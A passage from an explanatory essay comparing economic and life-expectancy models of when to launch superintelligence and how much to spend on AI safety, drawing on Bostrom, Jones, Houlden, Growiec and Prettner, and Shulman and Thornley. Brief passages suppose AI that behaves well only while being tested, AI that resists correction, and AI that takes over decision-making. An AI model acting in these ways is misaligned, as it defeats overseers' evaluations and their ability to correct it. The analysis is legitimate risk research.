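Counting the years people have already lived solves the problem. If the launch fails, a 30-year-old who would otherwise die at 70 has still had a life of 30 years. The highest risk of failure they would accept is then 78% at a curvature of 1 and 42% at a curvature of 2. So even strong risk aversion doesn't rule out a launch, but the answer depends heavily on whether we count a sudden death as a short life or as no life at all.

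### What the limit does and doesn't mean

The 97% is a break-even point for average life expectancy. At exactly that risk, the average is 40 years with or without a launch, but a launch brings a 97% chance that everyone is dead today and a 3% chance that they live for 1,400 years on average. (Whether a 97% risk to everyone is as bad as killing 97% of people is a further question.)

An average can also rise while most people's prospects get much worse. If the catastrophe probability is above 50%, a launch will most likely kill you immediately, even if it raises your life expectancy. Suppose you care mainly about being alive in ten years. In Bostrom's model, your chance is 78% without a launch, so launching helps only if the catastrophe probability is below 22%. With the actual worldwide death rate of about 0.76% a year, your chance without a launch is around 93%, so the catastrophe probability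 would have to be below roughly 7%. A young parent who wants to see their children grow up may reasonably care more about the chance of being alive in ten years than about average life expectancy.

If the risk is below the limit, launching now is better than never launching, but waiting for AI to become safer might be better than either.

Bostrom objects to reading the limit as a recommendation. When a commenter said that the model would accept a 97% risk, he replied that it isn't meant to show that such a risk is "acceptable", and that saying so could be highly misleading. He said it shows only that, if the assumptions hold, a launch raises life expectancy as long as the risk is below that limit. He added that the model ignores diminishing value and the question of who gets the extra years. This is a fair description of the model, but he is partly responsible for the misunderstanding, since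 the captions of both his tables call these percentages "Acceptable AI-risk".

In his conclusion, Bostrom suggests that the highest tolerable probability of a misaligned superintelligence could be even higher than the limit for extinction, plausibly as high as 100%, because such a system might not kill everyone. But some people's survival isn't enough to make the launch worthwhile. If a misaligned superintelligence killed half of humanity and left the rest to live out their usual 40 years, the average would fall to 20. For the average to rise, the survivors would have to live more than 80 years, so the system would also have to provide the medicine, or at least let people use it.

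## When is it worth waiting for AI to become safer?

People who wait for AI to become safer risk dying first, like a heart patient who waits for a more skilful surgeon. Bostrom uses his second model to find the launch date that would give people now alive the longest lives on average.

### The timing rule

Suppose that a launch today would kill everyone with probability p0, and that each year of safety work lowers this probability by a fixed fraction. The risk after t years is

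p(t) = p0 × e^(−rt)

where r is the continuous version of the yearly rate. For 10% a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

Until the launch, people die at the hazard m0, which is 2.5% a year in the model. After a successful launch, they die at the much lower hazard m1, which is 1/1,400. If the launch happens after t years, the average person can expect to live for another

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 × t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 × t) × (1 − p(t)) / m1

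years. The first part is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second part is their chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years.

To find the best date, we can ask whether waiting slightly longer would raise this total. Differentiating E(t) shows that it would, as long as

r × p + m1 > m0 × (1 − p)

where p is the risk at that moment. The term r × p is the amount by which the risk falls in a year. The tiny term m1 is the year of ordinary life that people get before the gamble, measured as a share of the 1,400 years they hope to win. On the right is the share of people who die during the year, multiplied by the chance that a launch would have saved them. So people should wait as long as a year's fall in the risk is bigger than the year's cost in deaths.

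As the risk falls, there is less of it left to remove, and a launch becomes more likely to save the people who are dying. The two sides become equal when the risk reaches (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r). The time it takes to get there is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

If t* is zero or negative, the risk is already low enough and people should launch immediately.

### Two worked cases

At 10% safety progress a year, the gain from waiting equals the loss when the risk is 18.6%. If the risk today is 20%, safety work lowers it at a rate of 2.1 percentage points a year. The loss from waiting a year is 2.5% × 80%, or 2.0 points, less 0.07 points for the year of ordinary life. Waiting is therefore only just worthwhile, and the formula gives a delay of 8.1 months.

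This delay makes little difference to the people it is meant to help. Launching immediately gives them an average of 1,120 years of life, and launching after 8.1 months adds about ten months to that.

If the risk today is 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. The launch still happens at a risk of 18.6%, since this level of risk depends only on the death rates and the speed of safety work. Average life expectancy rises from 700 years to about 910, although in the model 21% of the people now alive die before the launch.

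Launching AI with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone counts as optimal only because the calculation maximises expected years of life and nothing else. One reader of Bostrom's forum post worked out how long people would wait if they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the 20% case, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months, and the risk at launch would be about 6%. They could still expect to live about 1,008 years.

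As long as safety work continues, rerunning the model later for whoever is then alive does not keep postponing the launch, because each new calculation starts from a lower risk. In the 50% case, the risk after five years is 29.5%, and the formula then gives a further 4.4 years, which is the same launch date as before. This answers another reader's worry that a three-year wait would still be three years when recalculated a year later, so that the launch would never come.

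### Why both fast and slow progress shorten the wait

The next table gives the best delay for different starting risks, calculated from the formula. The second column shows the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

| Safety progress per year | Launch once risk is down to | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93.4% | At once | At once | At once | 16.9 years |
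| 1% | 69.3% | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

These figures match Bostrom's except for a 95% risk at 1% progress, where his forum version gives 14.3 years, the correct answer for an 80% risk. A reader who recomputed the table pointed this out. One line of the derivation with discounting in Bostrom's appendix also has a wrong sign, but his final formula is correct.

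Waiting is worthwhile for longest when safety work progresses at a moderate rate. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves little while people keep dying, so developers might as well launch. With no progress at all, the choice is between launching now and never launching, and launching now is better if the risk is below 97.1%. If progress is very fast, the safety work is soon finished and the wait is short. At a starting risk of 50%, the longest worthwhile delay is 9.6 years, which occurs when progress is about 7.6% a year. At a starting risk of 20%, it is 3.3 years, at about 24% a year.

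This means someone who accepts the model and thinks the risk is 20% should never support a ten-year delay, however fast they expect safety work to progress. But the rate of progress does affect how much danger remains at launch. At 50% progress a year, people wait until they have removed nearly all of the danger, while at 1% they give up on removing it and launch with the danger almost unchanged.

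### Discounting, a better life and risk aversion

Bostrom adds the refinements from the simple model one at a time. The table shows what they do to four of his cases.

| Assumptions | Risk 20%, progress 10% | Risk 50%, progress 10% | Risk 50%, progress 1% | Risk 80%, progress 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | At once | 14.3 years |
| 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
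| 3% discounting, life afterwards twice as good | At once | 6.7 years | At once | 27.1 years |
| The same, with risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting lengthens the delay because it reduces the value of the long life that a successful launch could bring. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life count as only 32.6, so a year of ordinary life before the launch is worth about 3% of that long life instead of 0.07%. This makes it more attractive to live some ordinary years before risking the launch. Impatient people also dislike waiting for the long life, but this matters less because they may never get it.

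The balance changes if life after the launch is twice as good. A year of ordinary life is then worth only about 1.5% of the value of a successful launch, while postponing a successful launch by a year still loses 3% of that value. When the risk is below about 50%, the expected loss from postponement is larger than the value of the extra year of ordinary life, so a higher discount rate leads to an earlier launch. For example, at a starting risk of 50% and 10% progress, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the delay from 7.7 years to 5.7. At a risk of 80% and 1% progress, the same change lengthens the delay from 22 years to 31, because the launch is more likely to fail than succeed.

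Waiting can be worthwhile even if AI would lead to an infinitely good future, because a short delay can make people more likely to reach that future at all. If they discount the future by 3% a year and safety progress cuts the risk by 10% a year, they should wait while the risk is above 34%. If the risk starts at 50%, that means waiting 3.6 years.

Risk aversion, using the power of 0.74 from the simple model, makes people somewhat more careful. With an initial risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, it lowers the risk at launch from about 25% to 21%. It also produces a few odd results that shouldn't guide launch plans, such as a three-day delay when the initial risk is 20% and progress is 0.1% a year. They arise because the utility function counts only years lived from today, which makes the first few days extremely valuable to someone who might otherwise get none.

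For people who care only about those now alive, some of the long delays are the same as never launching. With discounting alone, a 50% initial risk and 0.1% safety progress a year, the best launch date is 142 years away. Only about 3% of the people now alive would still be living then in the model, and in reality none would.

### How many people die in a year of waiting?

These delays depend heavily on the assumed death rate of 2.5% a year. Bostrom chose that rate to match the average remaining life, which is what matters when choosing between launching now and never launching. The choice of when to launch depends on how many people will die in the next year if nobody launches. A rate of 2.5% implies 205 million deaths, but the actual figure is about 62 million, or 0.76% of the population.

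If we put 0.76% into the formula and change nothing else, the risk at which people should launch falls from 18.6% to 6.1%. At 10% safety progress, the best delay rises from 8 months to 11.3 years for a starting risk of 20%, and from 9.4 years to 20 years for a starting risk of 50%.

This overcorrects, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. Suppose instead that it starts at 0.76% and rises by about 3.7% a year, which keeps the average remaining life at 40 years. The rule for waiting stays the same, except that m0 is now the death rate at the time. The best delay is then about 8.4 years for a starting risk of 20%, with a risk at launch of about 8%, and 15 years for a starting risk of 50%, with a risk at launch of about 10%.

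Whether to use a rising or a constant rate depends on whose lives count. The rising rate is better if only people alive today count, because they grow older during the wait. If children born during the wait also count once they exist, the constant rate is more accurate, because those children keep the population young.

The length of the delay also depends on when treatments arrive. If they take ten years to reach people after the launch, a year's delay harms the people who die in the year the treatments would otherwise have arrived. Those people would come from an older population with a higher death rate. With the rising death rate, this shortens the delay in the 20% case from 8.4 years to about 6, which is still many times longer than 8 months.

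The other way to defend a 2.5% annual hazard is to include other disasters. In a reply to a reader, Bostrom mentions nuclear war, engineered pandemics and a breakdown of order, and says that the person-affecting view would favour a much slower pace if people were individually and collectively safe. These dangers do count against waiting. But to reach 2.5%, they would have to kill an expected 1.7% of humanity every year, more than twice as many people as disease, ageing and accidents kill now, and he gives no estimate anywhere near that.

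Correcting the death rate makes less difference in the richer models, because deaths are only part of what people lose by waiting. With 3% discounting and a life twice as good after launch, people also lose by living longer under present conditions. With the rising death rate and 10% safety progress, the best delay goes from nothing to a little over two years for a 20% risk, and from 6.7 years to about ten for a 50% risk. The case for launching soon still has some force, but it depends more on impatience for a better life and less on saving people from death.

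### Pausing once the system exists

In the model so far, people could launch superintelligence at any time, and a year of safety work was equally useful whenever it happened. But nobody can launch a superintelligence today, so Bostrom divides the time before launch into the years until AGI is ready to deploy and a deliberate pause after that. Safety work speeds up at the start of the pause, then slows again as researchers run out of the easier problems.

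He divides the pause into four periods. The next table shows the rates in his first scenario and how they change a 50% risk. The last column uses his formula with 3% discounting and a life twice as good. It leaves out risk aversion, which would lower the limits somewhat.

| Period after AGI exists | Length | Yearly fall in risk | A 50% risk ends the period at | Launching beats waiting below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
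| Very rapid progress | 3.6 months | 70% | 35% | 3% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% | 12% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% | 37% |
| Very slow progress | No end | 2% | – | 53% |

The highest risk worth accepting rises sharply when safety work slows down. Someone facing a 26% risk should keep waiting while that risk is falling by a quarter each year, but should launch once it is falling by only a twentieth each year. If AGI already exists, the best pause in Bostrom's results is therefore 3.6 months for a risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. At a risk of 1%, people should launch immediately.

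Each of these pauses ends when one of his periods ends, so their lengths mostly reflect his guesses about how long safety work will stay productive. If the fast period lasted three years instead of one, the best pause at a 50% risk would be 3.3 years. The more useful result is that a pause should continue as long as it is still reducing the risk quickly.

The best pause is shorter when safety researchers have had more time before AGI arrives. In one scenario, AGI is 20 years away and the risk falls by 10% each year. A risk of 50% today then drops to about 6% by the time AGI arrives, and the best pause is 3.6 months.

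In Bostrom's model, people can also choose how quickly they reach AGI, and in many cases they should hurry. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in 20 years, safety work lowers the risk by 5% a year until then, and the risk today is 50%. The best plan in the model is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch, 18.7 years before AGI would normally arrive. Even if the risk today is 99%, people should launch more than nine years early.

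Hurrying makes sense in the model because 1.3 years of working on the real system lowers the risk by 48%, about as much as 13 years of working without it. But launching early still carries a 26% risk, compared with about 9% if people waited the full 20 years and then took the same 1.3-year pause.

The survival case for hurrying depends on the assumed death rate. With a constant rate of 2.5%, someone now alive has a 72% chance of living through the early launch and a 53% chance of living through the late one. If the rate instead starts at 0.76% and rises as people age, the chances are 73% and 71%, so hurrying adds only two percentage points. In that case, someone who wants a better life sooner would still prefer to hurry, but someone who mainly wants to survive has little reason to take the extra risk.

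### If death rates change

Death rates could also rise or fall around the time AGI arrives, and Bostrom thinks a sudden rise is more likely than a sudden fall. The table shows how the best pause changes when AGI already exists and safety work follows the four periods above.

| Death rate during the pause | Risk 5% | Risk 20% | Risk 50% | Risk 80% | Risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles to 5% | 2.9 months | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5.0 years |
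| Stays at 2.5% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Falls to 0.07% | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 24.7 years |
| Falls to 0.07%, with 1.5% discounting | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years | 41.2 years |

The first three rows use 3% discounting. Doubling the death rate often makes little difference, because the early months of a pause lower the risk quickly enough to still be worthwhile. Nearly eliminating death makes much more difference when the risk is high. Even then, people don't wait forever, because they still want the better life that a successful launch would bring.

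The actual death rate of 0.76% lies between the second and third rows. The best pause should therefore be between 1.3 and 6.3 years for a risk of 50%, and between 6.3 and 18 years for a risk of 80%. Bostrom summarizes the best pauses as "months or a small number of years." That still holds for moderate risks, but the best pauses for high risks may be longer.

People can take better medicine into account before it arrives. Suppose they became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years. Bostrom points out that a 50-year delay would then lead to about as many deaths as a delay of less than ten years at today's death rates. The first five years would count in full, and the next 45 would count as about four and a half. Anyone who thinks such a breakthrough is fairly likely should favour a longer delay today. Bostrom varies the death rate to show this effect but doesn't estimate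 how likely the breakthrough is, an omission one of his readers complained about. His main tables therefore assume that it won't happen.

### Launching only when tests go well

In the models so far, people know exactly how dangerous the system is, but in Bostrom's last model they have to find out. When AGI first exists, its probability of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work lowers the true risk through the same four periods. Each time it removes another fifth of the risk, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing.

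The seven possible risks initially average 50%, and safety work has lowered that average to 40% by the time of the first test. If the system passes, people consider the more dangerous possibilities less likely, and the average falls to 24%. If it fails, the average rises to 64%. A single test is therefore quite informative about whether a system is terrible, but much less informative about smaller differences in risk. For example, a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a pass is only weak evidence that the risk is 10% rather than 20%.

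At each step, people compare the value of launching now with the value of waiting for more safety work and perhaps another test. Bostrom starts from the final date and works backwards in steps of 0.05 years to find the best choice for every time and every set of beliefs. The result is a policy instead of a launch date, under which people launch early if a system keeps passing its tests and continue to work on it if it keeps failing.

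When AGI already exists, later progress is 5% a year, and people can test systems, the average delay before launch is 1.4 years for a system that started with a true risk of 1%. People would have launched it immediately if they had known how safe it was. The average delay is 8.9 years for a system that started at 99%. Without tests, people would have to choose the same pause for every system, and the best choice would be 3.9 years. The tests raise the average delay to 5.05 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%.

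Tests can make launches earlier and riskier on average. If progress in the third period is 10% a year instead of 5%, tests shorten the average delay from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are still better off by the model's standards, because the safer systems launch years earlier. Expected utility rises by about 3% in this case and by less than 4% in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios.

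He attributes the small gains partly to how rare and insensitive the tests are. At the rates in the table of periods, the first test comes after about two months, the second after seven and the third after 20 months. The model doesn't account for the fact that real developers could run many more tests and use the failures to decide what to fix.

But the model also makes two assumptions that favour testing. First, it assumes that each result is independent of the others, so ten passes are much better evidence than one. If all ten tests had the same blind spot, the later passes would add very little. Second, it assumes that a dangerous system can't recognise a test and behave well until it is over. How far real tests fall short of these assumptions is an empirical question, but a policy of launching after repeated passes depends on the tests being reliable.

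### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom advises developing AGI quickly and then being ready to slow down, which he condenses into the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He cares more about being ready to slow down. He thinks competition and technical difficulty largely determine when AGI arrives, while company leaders or governments may be able to choose whether to pause once it does. A few months of delay at that point could also reduce the risk more than the same delay earlier.

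The advice to reach AGI quickly and then pause depends on safety work speeding up sharply once AGI exists. If the risk kept falling by 5% a year throughout, a year of safety work before AGI would be worth exactly as much as a year after it, so there would be no reason to hurry to AGI before pausing. With 3% discounting and life twice as good after launch, people facing a 50% risk would want about 5.7 years of safety work before launching, whether it took place before or after AGI.

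The burst of progress also has to be just as large for developers who hurried. In the model, 1.3 years of work on a finished system halves the risk whether researchers have spent 20 years preparing or none. That seems doubtful, because researchers who had spent those years learning how to inspect AI systems would probably learn more from the finished system than those who had to invent their methods during the pause. A newly built AGI also has to be safe enough to study, or much of the risk comes before the pause can help.

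Finally, somebody has to be able to stop and be willing to act on a failed test, which Bostrom calls crucial to the value of testing. In the earlier case, AGI is 20 years away, the risk is 50% today, and safety work lowers it by 5% a year. If developers build AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years, someone now alive has a 73% chance of living through a successful launch, using the death rate that starts at 0.76% and rises. If they build it immediately and competition forces them to skip the pause, the chance is 50%. If they take the full 20 years and skip the pause, it is 66%.

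## How do economists trade extinction risk against growth and health?

Bostrom measures the benefits of AI in years of life. Economists often convert lives into money, or into years of consumption, to compare living longer with living better. They have used this method to ask how much risk is worth taking for faster growth, and how much people should pay to make AI safer.

### What is a statistical life worth?

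Suppose that 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. On average, one of them dies, and together they receive $10 million. Economists call this $10 million the *value of a statistical life*. It is the total that many people want in return for each taking a small risk, not the amount one person would pay to avoid certain death.

Economists get such figures by asking people directly or by watching what they do, as Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* For example, people pay for bike helmets and smoke alarms, and employers pay more for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

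If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, cutting one person's risk of death by 1 percentage point is worth $100,000. This is already an extrapolation, because the change in risk is a hundred times larger than the risks of around 1 in 10,000 that the studies usually look at. Few people could pay $100,000 at once, since US GDP is only about $85,000 per person.

A typical 40-year-old American has about 40 years left, so $10 million comes to $250,000 per year of life, about six times average yearly consumption of $40,000. People value a year of life at more than a year's spending because the last dollars they spend buy minor comforts, while dying means losing everything, including food and friends.

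### How long should people run a dangerous AI?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year it runs. A planner who wants the best for everyone decides how many years to run it. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that survivors keep their new level of consumption forever.

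Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk and c consumption as a multiple of today's. The value of a year of life at that level of consumption is u(c), and being dead counts as zero. After T years of use, c is e^(gT) and the chance of survival is e^(−δT), so the planner chooses T to maximise

e^(−δT) × u(c)

Running the AI slightly longer costs δ × u(c) in expected lives. It also adds g × c to consumption, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. The planner should stop when the cost equals the gain:

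u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The planner therefore stops when that value reaches growth divided by risk. Population size and the discount rate don't affect this stopping point, because they multiply the cost and the gain equally.

A year of life is currently worth 6 years of consumption, which is less than growth divided by risk, 10, so the planner switches the AI on. As people get richer, additional money matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. Once a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, further growth no longer justifies the risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is 5, which is already below 6, so the planner never switches the AI on. The planner starts the AI only if the yearly risk is at most 1.67%.

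How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on the curvature of utility, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. In Bostrom's model, it applied to extra years of life instead. With a curvature of 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption is equally good, while with a higher curvature each doubling adds less than the one before.

| Curvature | Value of a year of life | Consumption when the planner stops | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
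|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 6 + ln(c) | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

Solving the rule for each curvature gives the same figures as Jones's table. With logarithmic utility, ln(c) has to rise by 4, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. With a curvature of 2, c has to rise only to 11/7, which takes four and a half years.

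Faster growth hardly changes how long more cautious planners would run the AI. If it made consumption grow by 30% a year, a planner with a curvature of 2 would run it for about five years instead of four and a half.

This is because utility has a ceiling when the curvature is above 1. With a curvature of 2, a year of life at average US consumption has a value of 6 on a scale that stops at 7. Even infinite wealth would make that life only 17% better, so money alone could never make life "twice as good", the improvement Bostrom assumes in many of his cases. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, and a planner who uses it would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite wealth. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly use curvatures above 1.

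The rule also gives different answers for rich and poor people. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption. They would want to start the AI if the yearly risk were below 4%, and would run it for 11 years if the risk were 1%. A planner who uses US averages is therefore more cautious than many of the people whose lives are at stake would be.

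### Why do health benefits matter so much?

In his second model, Jones adds the possibility that AI helps people live longer. The planner now either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it, and all the extinction risk comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The discount rate is 1%, after an allowance for births. The table shows the highest risk the planner would accept.

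| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For a planner whose utility function has a curvature of 2, halving mortality would justify far more extinction risk than infinite wealth would. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change how long people live. Extra years of life aren't subject to the ceiling that limits the value of extra consumption.

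Most of the 29% follows from the formula for discounted life expectancy that we used for Bostrom's model. Adding the 1% discount rate to both mortality rates gives a limit of 1 − (0.005 + 0.01) / (0.01 + 0.01), or 25%. Faster growth accounts for the other four percentage points.

If mortality fell to Bostrom's 1 in 1,400, Jones's formula would put the highest acceptable extinction risk at about 50% for a curvature of 2. So an economist who is very cautious about gambling for wealth can still come close to Bostrom's position if they share his hopes for medicine. If they think AI will bring growth but little extra life, they should refuse a risk above 5%.

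Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. Jones lowers the discount rate by about one and a half percentage points in a scenario where AI brings infinite wealth. With a utility curvature of 2 and no health benefits, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3%, because the future lost in a catastrophe now counts for more. If the AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%.

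The 91% depends on birth rates staying the same, so that lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. Jones also describes a world in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespans then doubles the population, which justifies a risk of up to 50% if later lives count fully. But if there were only room for a fixed number of people, longer lives would mean fewer births, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would gain nothing from them.

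### Growth without AI, and pauses

Jones's first model has no economic growth once the AI is off, which makes running it look better than it should. Tom Houlden, in a forum post on *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year and spreads the risk over the years the AI runs. In the case closest to Jones's 40 years, with a curvature of 1.01, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. In another case, the planner no longer switches the AI on.

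This is because the AI now adds only 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10, and because a catastrophe destroys a future that would have become richer anyway. These changes eliminate the four and a half years for which Jones would run the AI. If curvature is 2, a planner with a discount rate below 7% should never start it. If the AI produces 30% growth, Houlden finds that ordinary growth changes the results only modestly.

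He then lets people pause before they switch the AI on. A six-month pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, and the AI brings 30% growth. The pause makes people better off only if curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. In the best case, it raises the value of the future by 3.27%. When these conditions aren't met, people lose a little because they have to wait for the growth.

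Houlden also calculates the best pause length when safety work lowers the yearly risk by about a tenth each year. The best pause is 5 years in one case, which lowers the risk to 0.6%, and 13 years in another, which lowers it to 0.27%. In August 2025, he announced that his code had contained an error and that the corrected results include recommended pauses missing from the original table. His original results therefore shouldn't count as evidence against pausing.

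In Houlden's model, nobody dies of ordinary causes during a pause, so the only harm from waiting is delayed wealth. In Bostrom's model, people who die before the launch also lose their chance of a much longer life. A full comparison would need to include both harms.

Houlden cites the economist Philip Trammell for a possible problem with the ceiling on utility. Very rich people today can buy things, such as modern medicines, that nobody could buy a thousand years ago. If AI keeps inventing new goods, the best life that money can buy may keep getting better, and estimates based on today's goods would put the ceiling too low. That would justify more risk than Jones's cautious cases suggest.

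### What if fast growth requires an AI takeover?

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach much more cautious conclusions in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They think explosive growth would require people to hand the important decisions over to AI, because slow human decision-making would otherwise hold the economy back. People could then no longer step in if something went wrong.

There are two routes to disaster in their model. The AI may have harmful aims from the start, or it may start with good aims but resist correction when circumstances change. If advanced AI arrives with probability p1, takes over with probability p2, has harmful aims with probability p3 and otherwise resists correction with probability p4, the probability of doom is

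p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

If all four probabilities are 50%, this comes to 19%. Separating the probabilities is useful because people can agree on the 19% for different reasons. Someone who expects a takeover but trusts the AI's aims would fund different safety work from someone who expects people to stay in charge.

In their main case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and the curvature is 1.5. The planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. (One passage gives this as 0.0028%, but their table shows a probability of 0.0028.) The planner also accepts AI that is certain to lead to extinction, as long as that happens at least 196 years from now, because at a 3% discount rate all the years after that add up to only about 0.3% of the value of the future.

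With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept an immediate risk of 45%. The drop from 45% to 0.28% is much steeper than in Jones's models, mostly because the models value life differently. Jones chooses his numbers so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, in line with what people pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner assume that life at a subsistence minimum has no value, and their tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum.

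At a curvature of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. A statistical life would then be worth about $700 million, compared with the $10 million that US agencies use. If we use Jones's value of six in their main case and change nothing else, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%, and the earliest acceptable date for certain extinction moves from 196 years to 63.

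Growiec and Prettner's caution therefore depends on a value of life far higher than any economists have measured. But they are right to include disasters that come after AI is launched. Jones's second model assumes that people who survive the launch are safe from AI forever, which is optimistic if they have handed it control. Growiec and Prettner leave out the possibility that AI lengthens lives, and they acknowledge that including it would make the gamble more attractive.

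### How much should people pay for safety?

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much people should give up for safety if nobody can stop AI development. Even with logarithmic utility, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The economy in their model grows by 30% a year, so this would put people only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been, though they would have to start by living on an eighth of what they have now.

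They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They cite an estimate that about $50 million was spent in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, compared with billions on making AI more capable. Safety spending has probably grown since then, but it is still far short of most of the world's consumption. However, the 87.5% is the most people would pay to remove the danger completely. How much they should spend depends on how much safety the money can buy.

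Jones (2025) models the spending decision in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starting with a comparison to Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. He admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

In his baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone over the next decade. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He counts only people alive now. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

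Jones also runs ten million simulations with different assumptions, in which the risk ranges from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year. It is at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly those where the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it.

These results seem higher than his own assumptions justify. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American. It would cut each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The discrepancy appears to arise because his equation includes ten years of benefits but only one year of lost consumption.

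If we count the lost consumption in all ten years, the best amount to spend in his baseline is zero. His 15.8% would be correct for a risk of 10% instead of 1%, and for a risk of 5% the best amount would be about 8% of GDP a year. The simulations use the same equation, so their results should be lower too.

This weakens the paper's claim that even a 1% risk justifies heavy spending, but many people think the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Under the corrected model, risks that high still justify spending a large share of GDP on safety. A smaller risk would also justify it if safety work were cheaper or more effective than he assumes.

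Shulman and Thornley are much more optimistic about how much spending can reduce the risk. They consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, including better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, and AI safety research. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe (one that kills at least 5 billion people) in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

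They deliberately use conservative estimates of the benefits. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying if such a catastrophe happened. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves an expected 181,500 American lives, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Discounting at 7% for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the measures are worthwhile even without counting future generations. With assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

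The weakest part of this calculation is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and judging that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. With their unfavourable numbers, the package pays for itself if it cuts the risk by 0.07 points, but not if it cuts it by 0.06. They expect safety spending to save at least ten times as many lives per dollar as it does in Jones's baseline.

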